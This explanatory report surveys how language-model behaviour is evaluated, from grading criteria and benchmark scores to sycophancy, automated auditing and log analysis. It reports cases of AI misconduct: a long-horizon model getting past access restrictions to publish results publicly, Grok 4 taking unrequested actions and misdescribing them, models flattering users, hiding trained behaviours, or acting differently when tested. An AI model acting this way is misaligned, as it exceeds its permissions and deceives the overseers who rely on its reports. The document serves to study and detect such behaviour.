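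PRISM found that the qualities ordinary people called important in its survey were only weakly correlated with the ones they later gave as reasons for choosing a reply. Kirk and colleagues say that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task could explain this, so people may still know what they want. But the result suggests that surveying claimants would be a poor substitute for showing them some replies.

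Practitioners have mostly come to the same view. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM Eval Part 2 Testing and Automation* describes how someone who knew SNAP well used the models a lot before anyone wrote the tests, to learn what good and bad replies look like. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise against writing a detailed scoring guide before looking at examples, because reviewers then concentrate on the listed items and overlook everything else. They recommend starting with free-form notes on what looks wrong, a method called open coding. Shankar also worked on the EvalGen study, so this advice is not independent confirmation of it.

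Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. They doubt that more time would have eliminated it, because people were adapting their criteria to what the model did. Those people may have been learning what mattered, or they may have been lowering their standards. For example, a caseworker who reads 50 replies that all leave out the appeal deadline may stop counting the omission as a fault. The change from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" could be either, and the study gives no way to tell which.

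Drift also makes it harder to compare models over time. If the city changes its criteria while reading one model's replies and then uses the changed criteria to test a new model, the two scores are comparable only if someone marks the old replies again. The city could reduce this problem by having people read replies from several models before they settle on the criteria, and by writing down the reason for each change.

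Having a person choose the criteria is still worthwhile. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on 100 product descriptions written by a model, 49 of which were bad. Using criteria chosen by a person, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while the automatic system caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed about 39% of the good ones, so neither was close to replacing a careful reader.

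### One expert or many people

Husain and Shankar advise small and medium-sized companies to appoint one subject expert as a "benevolent dictator", who listens to others but has the final say on quality. For a mental health chatbot, the expert might be a psychologist. Husain and Shankar think having one decision-maker prevents conflicting labels and endless discussion. They add that if a company seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad.

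The advice is sensible for a small team that would otherwise test nothing. One person can start immediately, and the team will know whom to ask about a doubtful case. hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) also advises letting the expert judge results and leaving the technical steps to others. For example, the expert would check whether an appointment now exists, not whether the software ran correctly. This division of work would suit an experienced caseworker.

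However, the guide reports no experiment comparing one expert with several, and Husain and Shankar sell training in their method, so they have an interest in making it look manageable. They describe their recommendations as opinions about what usually works. They also accept that larger organisations, or ones that work across cultures, may need several reviewers, and recommend measuring those reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

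Suppose the lawyer and the caseworker each mark the same 100 replies. Each passes 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 84. Even if their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 replies by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so the 84% figure overstates how closely their judgments match. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been, which gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

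Husain and Shankar would have the two reviewers discuss the other 16 replies, clarify the scoring guide and mark the affected replies again. This works if the guide was unclear, but it won't resolve a conflict of interests. If the lawyer thinks every reply should mention the right to appeal and the caseworker thinks mentioning it scares people, a clearer guide only makes it more obvious whose view was rejected.

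Some replies also need more than one expert to grade them. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a small trial in which a user switched to Haitian Creole and the model continued in Creole. A lawyer who reads only English can't grade that conversation. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on machine translation in such cases, because a translation can lose meaning and because people's idea of a good answer depends partly on their culture.

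A benefits assistant at least has a single subject, but a general-purpose model is far too broad for one expert by Husain and Shankar's test. Their advice is therefore much more useful to the city than to the company that made the model.

The Collective Intelligence Project instead wants to involve many more kinds of people, including in choosing what to study. In an essay, it argues that evaluators should care about effects on people, since a model's words matter only through what they lead to. It adds that AI companies can't measure most of these effects alone. To learn about romantic relationships with chatbots, for example, it suggests that psychologists run randomised trials and companies analyse their usage data. For the benefits assistant, this could mean following claimants for a few months to see whether they received the money they were owed.

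Participation need not be expensive. PRISM paid people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so payments to its 1,500 participants came to about £16,000. Finding the right participants is harder, because few members of a general public panel will have lost a benefit recently, and an online panel may leave out people who struggle with websites. More seriously, the essay doesn't explain what to do when participants disagree. If 10,000 people rate the assistant and the city takes the average, it will again be choosing blindly between models A and B.

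The city could use both approaches, since they mostly test different things. Lawyers and caseworkers should check whether the advice is correct, while claimants should judge whether they understood it and could act on it. Only claimants can report whether the money came. When these judgments conflict, an official who answers to the public should decide which matters more and publish the reasons. The decision will still favour someone, but people will know whom and can object.

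### What someone can learn from a score

Most people who make decisions about the assistant will see only the results. The most relevant ones come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, last updated in June 2026, which tests how well models help people with SNAP. The best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of the questions correctly. Vals AI concludes that no general-purpose model is good enough to trust with SNAP guidance.

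A city official can reasonably infer that a leading model made many mistakes on realistic questions about benefits, and that buying the top-ranked model does not solve the problem. As with other benchmarks, the 28% error rate may not carry over to real use, and it does not distinguish a slightly wrong amount from a missed deadline that costs a family its food money. Vals AI also found that how models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew, so a version connected to the city's own rulebook might score quite differently. The official would also need to know how often caseworkers get the same questions wrong.

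The language around a score can also mislead. Vals AI no longer runs this benchmark on new models because performance has "saturated". Specialists usually take this to mean that scores have stopped rising or are too close together to separate the models. An official could easily take it to mean that the models have mastered the subject, even though the best model got more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

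Rankings give even less information. Petrova and colleagues' main score is the number of points a model could expect from one comparison with each of the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average score is always 13.5, however good or bad the 28 models are. A model near the top might still be unsuitable for giving advice, and one model would come last even if all of them were excellent.

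Propel's *Beyond Average* describes a related loss of information in the answers themselves. Someone with a question about SNAP might ask a library volunteer, a caseworker and other recipients online, and each would frame the same facts a little differently. The person has to reconcile three answers, but can see that they differ. A single confidence score on a model's answer hides this kind of disagreement, and a single quality score hides disagreement among the experts who graded the answer.

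*DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) proposes reporting results separately for each context of use. Every evaluation would cover five qualities: following instructions, making sense, giving stable answers when the wording changes, admitting ignorance, and cost. Accuracy isn't one of the five because many tasks have no right answer. The people deploying the model would add their own criteria. A psychiatrist might check whether it discourages self-harm and avoids agreeing with delusions, while a school might add accuracy and check whether the model sticks to a teacher's marking scheme.

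This would give the city results it could connect to its own work, but someone still has to set the weights. Suppose one model scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for plain language, and another scores 75 and 85. If the lawyer gives accuracy 80% of the weight, the first model wins 84 to 77. If the claimants weight the two equally, the second wins 80 to 75. Shrivastava lists competing stakeholders as an open problem. The paper is only a proposal, and the planned comparison of the resulting rankings with those of human experts was still future work.

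Another option is to report how many failures of each kind to expect. Suppose lawyers check 1,000 real questions about missed payments and find that the assistant gave the wrong deadline in 30 cases. If 5,000 people a month ask about this, the city should expect about 150 of them to get the wrong deadline, or roughly 100 to 200 allowing for sampling error. An official can understand that estimate without knowing anything about language models, compare it with the number of mistakes caseworkers make, and decide whether to put a warning on the page or send these questions to a person.

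For the city, this is better than a score for each quality, since nobody can tell from a mark of 85 for plain language what will happen to claimants. But it is also more demanding, because the city needs a fair sample of real questions and a separate rate for each group that might get worse service. If 200 of the 1,000 questions came from people who don't speak English, and 6 of the answers to them gave a wrong deadline, the rate for that group would also be 3%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. To know it as precisely as the overall rate, the city would need about 1,000 questions from that group alone.

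No single organisation can collect all of this. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), written on behalf of a group at Google DeepMind, suggests dividing the responsibility. Developers are best placed to test what a model can do. Public authorities and the companies that build products with the model should examine how it works for different groups of users. Wider public stakeholders are best placed to assess its effects on society. For the benefits assistant, the developer would test whether the model can apply the rules, the city would check whether claimants understand the advice, and researchers or charities might study whether fewer eligible people go without benefits.

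In the group's 2023 review of safety evaluations of generative AI, 85.6% of the evaluations covered only capability, 9.1% covered people's interaction with the system and 5.3% covered effects on society. These shares may have changed since. The division also depends on cooperation that nobody has to provide. A charity can't study the assistant's effects without the city's records, and a city may buy a model without knowing what its developer tested.

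Even with good cooperation, a failure rate covers only the failures someone has decided to count. If the assistant's advice were correct but so cold that some claimants gave up on applying, those claimants would not be among the 150 people with the wrong deadline.

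## Why can the undesirable behaviours not all be listed in advance?

The city did not count cold replies because nobody had thought of coldness as a fault. Tests also miss faults for other reasons, and the remedy depends on how much people already know about the fault.

The city knows that its assistant sometimes gives the wrong deadline, but before the lawyers check, it doesn't know the prevalence of this behaviour (the share of replies in which it occurs). Checking more replies will show how common it is.

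The city may also want an assistant that doesn't discourage people from applying. It can name this behaviour, but it's unclear exactly which replies count as discouraging. If the assistant warns that the form takes two hours, one caseworker may call the reply discouraging and another may call it honest. Checking more replies won't help until the caseworkers agree on what counts.

Other undesirable behaviours can't be listed because nobody has identified them yet. Suppose the assistant regularly ended its replies by offering to draft an appeal, and hundreds of claimants accepted and filed appeals they had no chance of winning. The city would have had no reason to test for this, since each offer looks helpful. To discover the problem, somebody would have to read many replies or investigate why so many appeals were being filed.

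Researchers may also have named a behaviour and studied it for years while the team that approves a release has no test for it. If the released model then shows that behaviour, outsiders cannot distinguish this from a failure nobody foresaw.

### When encouragement becomes flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers used to measure it mainly with false factual claims, for instance by checking whether a model would agree that Nice is the capital of France. Sycophancy is easy to identify in such cases because the claim is wrong. It is much harder to identify when someone describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was to blame.

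A 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, tried to measure sycophancy about people's conduct. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the team gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

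Comparing models with people gives researchers a boundary between acceptable and undesirable behaviour, but where it falls depends on which people they choose. Strangers on a forum for judging others may be harsher than a friend or a counsellor. However, the models also approved of clearly harmful actions, such as forging a signature, 47% of the time, which would probably still be too often by the standards of a gentler group.

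### How unlisted behaviours arise

Developers don't specify a language model's habits one by one. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The developer chooses the signals, but the model can pick up any habit that happens to accompany high scores.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained that the model was oddly familiar, staff counted its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch. A later investigation found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the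 datasets the team checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score replies higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

That signal applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded style can spread to other replies, especially when developers reuse a model's output as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it showed the same behaviour.

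A single mention of a goblin is harmless, so a tester who reads replies one at a time has no reason to object to it and is unlikely to notice that such mentions are becoming more common. Suppose the word appears in 1 in 1,000 replies from one model and is 175% more common in the next. Someone who reads 200 replies from the new model will probably not see it at all. Repetition matters more when the content is important to the user. A kind word is welcome after a bad week, but if a model praises every business plan, people can't use its praise to judge whether their own plan is any good.

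Other behaviours look fine until someone measures their effects. In the *Science* study's experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Users still preferred the sycophantic models, so their ratings would have favoured sycophancy. A more neutral tone made no difference. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what matters is what the model tells people about their actions. The experiments measured what people intended to do about imagined or remembered conflicts, not whether anyone apologised, so the effect in real life could be smaller.

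### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that carries information over from earlier chats. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

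The combined model then went through the usual checks.

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed datasets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
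| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the model, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | The users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company decided to rely on the good numbers despite the testers' unease.

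The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from users' feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

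In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI also announced changes to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some launches, in which volunteers would give feedback before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

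Sycophancy was a known behaviour before this episode, but the release team was not measuring it. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that researchers outside the company had already studied it in some depth.

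OpenAI also misjudged the evidence it did have. Willison (2025), commenting on the company's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its hands-on testers. Lambert finds the decision easier to understand, since he estimates that a release involves hundreds of measurable signals and says researchers naturally trust a measurement over a hunch.

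The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in a test of whether people like the model. The test's measures also included the ratings that had probably pushed the model towards sycophancy in training, so the test and the training had the same bias.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Lambert notes that models often seem odd in ways that are difficult to pin down. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of a serious problem, up from 10%. That would justify taking a few days to read the replies that bothered them, but perhaps not cancelling the launch. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside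 the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

Some companies now routinely test for sycophancy, often in conversations where a second language model plays the user. Anthropic includes it among the tendencies that people can test with Petri, an open-source tool for such conversations, and has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes simulated users who hold long, deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These topics overlap with the harms of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI scores every reply in a conversation instead of only the last one, so it can catch a model that starts well but gradually gives in to the user.

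Results from simulated conversations don't always match results from real ones. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The simulation may have exposed a weakness that real conversations seldom trigger, or the live trial may have included too few conversations about self-harm to show the difference. OpenAI says it will investigate.

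### A failure that appeared only in use

Evaluators can write a test for sycophancy because they already know that models can be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company calls novel and that its tests had missed. A limited number of staff had been using a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction on what they could access, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it.

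In one case, staff told the model to post its results only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on included a request to post them publicly. The model got past the restrictions on its access and published the results. In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The old tests had probably missed the problem because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods and stop before behaviour that emerges later in a task can appear.

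Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's report on the model, a team first spent 24 hours on about a dozen kinds of assessment. The most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. A monitored trial still exposes people to the failures it finds, but a few hundred employees can deal with them better than hundreds of millions of customers could.

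### Finding more of them before release

Before anyone uses a model, developers can bring in experts for red teaming. OpenAI has both staff and outsiders red-team its most advanced models, partly to check for known harms and partly to find new ones. Its August tests reuse attacks from earlier red teaming to check whether users can trick GPT-5.6 into giving harmful help.

The problems that red teaming finds depend on who the experts are and what they think to try. A virologist will find dangers that a programmer would miss, but neither is likely to spend three weeks telling the model about a failing marriage. Red teams also usually play hostile users, whereas most people who talked to GPT-4o in April 2025 weren't hostile, and the undesirable behaviour appeared without provocation.

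Another option is to have a language model write the tests, which is much faster than writing them by hand. In 2022, more than two years before the GPT-4o update, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models write large sets of questions about other models' opinions and tendencies. The researchers found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them.

Bloom, a newer tool from Anthropic, also generates tests automatically. A person specifies a behaviour precisely, checks a few sample tests and then has the tool run many more. This is a good way to measure how common that behaviour is. But the person still has to name the behaviour and decide what counts as an example of it, so Bloom mostly adds tests for behaviours that people have already listed.

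Petri leaves more to the models. A person writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation, such as one where the model being tested receives private information that could clear somebody's name. An auditor model then plays the user over several turns and makes up the rest, including any tool results. A judge model scores the transcript for many kinds of behaviour, regardless of what the seed was about. Because the auditor can follow up on whatever the model being tested does, Petri can find behaviours that the seed's author didn't have in mind. When Anthropic's researchers read transcripts of Grok 4, a model from xAI, they found that it would take actions nobody had requested and misdescribe them when questioned.

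Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds to the collection, bringing it to 181. Two different auditors ran every seed on each model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and both rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its best model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit.

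These scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often a behaviour will occur in practice. Anthropic explains that they depend on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave in a particular way, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Researchers brainstorm the seeds, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. Petri therefore still depends on people to imagine the situations, though not what the model will do in them.

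In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor can find a behaviour that nobody has described to it. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or self-promotion, and also trained them not to confess. The auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The success rate was 30.9% when the auditor could also read Petri transcripts and summaries of them, and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many different texts for the audited model to continue.

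Petri's result is partly due to its seeds, which at that time were largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. Petri still helped the auditor identify some behaviours. The auditor identified a tendency to defer to users, which is close to sycophancy, in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri material and 17 without it. It identified a behaviour related to animal welfare less often with the material, in 37 runs compared with 60 without it.

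The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But it also had the advantage of having been told that there was something to find. The auditor of a new model doesn't have that information, so it can't tell whether an audit that finds nothing has failed.

An audit can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a check that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. In some of the more realistic scenarios, the temptation to misbehave was too subtle for the model to notice.

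*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) avoids some of this by starting from real coding sessions. The auditor takes over partway through, so it only has to keep the session believable. When a judge compared these audits with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time, and audits that Petri had built from scratch 29% of the time.

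Lim and Neo tested three models on 100 sessions and found a different weakness in each. For example, Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an instruction, so a programmer who asks why some code is slow may find that the model has rewritten it. Lim and Neo learned of the general problem, that models do more than the user asked for, from reports by AI companies, which had found it by monitoring internal use. Independent researchers can't see those records. Starting from real sessions helps them measure the problem better, but they still needed the companies to notice it first.

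### Does a published specification supply the list?

One could object that developers have already written the list. Lambert says that the public can learn from the Model Spec roughly what OpenAI's tests would be, and he wants every leading laboratory to publish something similar. If he is right, evaluators could turn each sentence of the document into a test.

The objection is partly correct, because existing rules covered both failures. The Model Spec ruled out sycophancy, and the long-running model broke a plain instruction about where to post its results. A specification is also useful after a failure, because it helps show that the behaviour was unintended. Lambert says that many well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, and the Model Spec is some evidence against that.

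A company can publish a rule for its model and still release the model without testing whether it follows the rule, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations. Writing those evaluations means deciding, for example, how much praise for a mediocre poem is too much, and whether to check after one message or fifty. A specification also records what the developer wants, and a city using the model may object to cold replies that the developer considers acceptable.

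General rules are also little help in deciding what to check. A rule requiring replies to be clear and suit the occasion would cover the goblins, but nobody would have thought to count goblins after reading it.

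## How are logs analysed from the bottom up?

OpenAI could count goblins only after somebody had noticed them. Bottom-up analysis starts with the noticing and leaves the counting for later.

Dubois and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and partners such as METR, which tests AI agents, divide log analysis into seven steps. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, prepares a database of logs, explores it, refines the question, builds a grader, validates the grader and analyses the results. They acknowledge that much of the knowledge about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, so the steps describe current good practice, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

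### Purpose and records

Dubois and colleagues ran agents on the Cybench puzzles to measure the agents' skill at computer security. They then read the logs to check whether anything had made the scores invalid.

They also recorded the test conditions. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on time, actions or submitted answers. The agents knew they were solving security tasks, but nobody had told them this was an evaluation. Such details help to rule out explanations. For example, these agents can't have failed because they ran out of time.

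Preparing the database means putting the logs into one format, removing personal information and checking that every model has the same number of attempts. Dubois and colleagues also removed incomplete runs. This preparation can change the result. If an agent crashes the computer it is working on, its run may be incomplete, and deleting that run would remove one of the worst failures from the analysis.

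The example describes 400 attempts at 40 puzzles, but its database contains 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 puzzles, so it is unclear exactly which runs the later results cover. The example still illustrates the method well.

### Choosing what to read

Nobody can read every transcript in a large collection, so the analyst has to choose which ones to read. Simple counts, such as the length of each transcript and the number of error messages, are an easy way to start. It also helps to look at what the tools returned. People discovered only later that some error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, included a folder named "benchmark", so the model could tell it was being tested.

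In *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest reading a random sample first. If it contains few problems, they recommend writing queries that test the limits of the product's rules. A small random sample can miss rare cases, but the other methods they list in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025) also have weaknesses. For example, an analyst can read the slowest conversations, but slowness may be unrelated to quality.

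Surprising test results are often the best place to look. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest reading cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one, and tasks where repeated attempts had very different results. Some transcripts are worth reading in full, but for others it is enough to read the beginning and end, or the five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

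Analysts need to read more conversations on rare but serious topics than a random sample would include. Suppose 500 of the city assistant's 10,000 conversations are with people who have no food in the house. A random sample of 200 would include about ten of them. An analyst could instead read 100 of these urgent conversations and 100 others. If 10 of the urgent conversations and 2 of the others contain a bad reply, the analyst learns that bad replies are much more common in the urgent conversations, where they do the most harm.

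To estimate the overall rate of bad conversations, the analyst then has to weight each group by its real share. Urgent conversations are 5% of the total but half of the sample, so the raw rate of 12 in 200, or 6%, is too high. In the sample, 10% of urgent conversations and 2% of the others were bad, which gives an overall rate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. People who read only the worst-looking transcripts often forget this correction, or can't make it because they didn't record how they chose the transcripts.

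In the Cybench example, the scores were surprisingly low. Dubois and colleagues found refusals in low-scoring transcripts, which suggested a cause. Reading those few transcripts could not show how common refusals were, or whether agents also refused in attempts that eventually succeeded.

### Notes first, categories later

People reading logs have to decide what to write down. Social scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, when they developed *grounded theory*, a method of building categories from interviews and other records instead of testing a theory chosen in advance. Several groups now apply this method to logs.

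Bottom-up analysis begins with *open coding*, or writing free-form notes. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar recommend that a subject expert do this for at least 30 transcripts before looking at any suggestions from a language model. At first, the expert should note only the earliest failure in each transcript, since one mistake often causes several later ones.

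*Axial coding* means sorting these notes into categories and counting them. Husain's *Evals* (2024) illustrates this with a text-message service for people who look after relatives. A note that the assistant suggested respite care again, although the user had discussed it the week before, goes under "memory". A note that the assistant gave practical tips to someone who was plainly anxious goes under "empathy". The developer had been considering general scores for qualities such as coherence. Husain objects that if such a score rises from 3.72 to 4.2, nobody can tell whether the service has improved. A fall in the number of forgotten conversations would be much easier to interpret.

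For agents, which may take hundreds of steps, the notes need to be more exact. The annotators in *AgentRx* (2026) recorded where each failure happened, described it concretely and gave a reason. They then marked the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. For example, if an agent misreads a date in step 4 and books the wrong flight in step 30, a developer who looks only at the end will try to fix the booking and miss the misread date.

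The analyst stops at *saturation*, when more transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure and don't change the existing categories. Husain and Shankar suggest roughly 100 varied transcripts as a guide. *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, from the same series, advises going past 100 while the analyst is still learning.

Saturation is a reasonable rule for common failures. A failure that occurs in 10% of transcripts will almost certainly appear in a random sample of 100, but one that occurs in 1% will be missed 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of what is still missing by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of transcripts read. If six kinds have each appeared once in 100 random transcripts, about 6% of further transcripts will contain a kind that isn't on the list yet.

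That estimate works only for random samples, and Husain and Shankar's current procedure doesn't sample randomly. After the first 30 transcripts, a language model searches the rest for likely examples of failures the expert has already described. This greatly reduces the reading, but a search for known failures is unlikely to find new ones, so the expert may reach saturation too early. Husain and Shankar reduce this risk by having the model group the transcripts first and choosing a varied initial set. Reading a few random transcripts at the end would also be a quick check for missed failures.

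### Automating the notes

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. One language model writes notes on each transcript, with a quotation as evidence. Another groups the notes from a batch into categories, and a third merges these into a running list. The process stops when very few new categories appear in two successive batches. A final model then describes how the categories relate.

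To test this, they used three benchmarks for which experts had already read about 500 transcripts each and listed the kinds of failure. The automated lists covered between 73% and 91% of the experts' categories. The lists did less well at explaining individual failures. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, their categories covered the expert's explanation for only 58% of transcripts.

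The system also found failures that weren't on the experts' lists. In one, an agent announces a change of plan and never carries it out, which is hard to classify if every failure has to go under either "planning" or "execution". On one benchmark, about 40% of the automated categories had no counterpart on the experts' list, but somebody has to read the evidence to decide which of those are real discoveries. The percentages also depend on GPT-5's judgement, because it decided whether the categories matched.

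The results are good enough to make the tool useful alongside a human reader. Relying on it alone for a new product would be risky, though, because without an expert list to compare against, the team couldn't tell what the tool had missed.

### What practitioners do

Many people who build products with language models already read outputs, but without much of this structure. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product to see how it felt. Fifteen consulted subject experts. Only three used language models as graders. One participant described standard benchmark suites as "bordering on useless" for the product.

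Some vibe checks were quite methodical. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompts for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The scores were still her own impressions, but she could compare them.

Most of the 13 researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* said that they often started with automatic metrics, but for a new task they usually relied on looking directly at the outputs. They typically looked at five to ten outputs. One researcher, who wanted to see rarer behaviour, had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand hundreds of times before she could automate the process. Participants also complained that reading a large block of outputs was overwhelming and felt too subjective.

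Both groups were small, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own networks. Model graders may also be more common now than in early 2025. Still, it is notable that people in such different jobs went back to reading.

Reading logs doesn't always lead to an improvement. The practitioners studied by van der Maden and colleagues often knew that the product had failed but couldn't tell whether the cause was the prompt, the search system that supplied documents, or the model. A log of the intermediate steps can help identify the cause. For example, it will show whether the search system returned the wrong document, in which case a better prompt probably won't solve the problem.

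### From a note to a grader

After reading the Cybench transcripts, Dubois and colleagues could narrow their question from whether to trust the evaluation to whether agents were failing because they refused. They also listed what to look for. An agent might refuse openly, or drift away from the task and do something unrelated.

They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but checking by hand revealed others it had missed. Models refused in many different ways, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A keyword search can also produce false alarms, for example when an agent apologises for a typing error and carries on.

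They therefore had a language model read each transcript and put it in one of four categories. The last column below gives a reasonable interpretation of each category.

| Category | What the agent does | What a failed attempt suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes an earnest attempt | It probably lacked the skill |
| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but makes real progress | It may have lacked the skill or the willingness |
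| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without saying so | Little about its skill |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task | Little about its skill |

An agent can refuse at first and comply later, so the grader had to read whole transcripts. Dubois and colleagues tested it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. Sometimes the grader started solving the security puzzle instead of grading the attempt, so they had to rewrite its instructions to make the task clearer.

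They recommend defining every category in detail, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. They also suggest asking the model for an explanation before its verdict, and splitting very long transcripts because models often overlook things in the middle of a long text.

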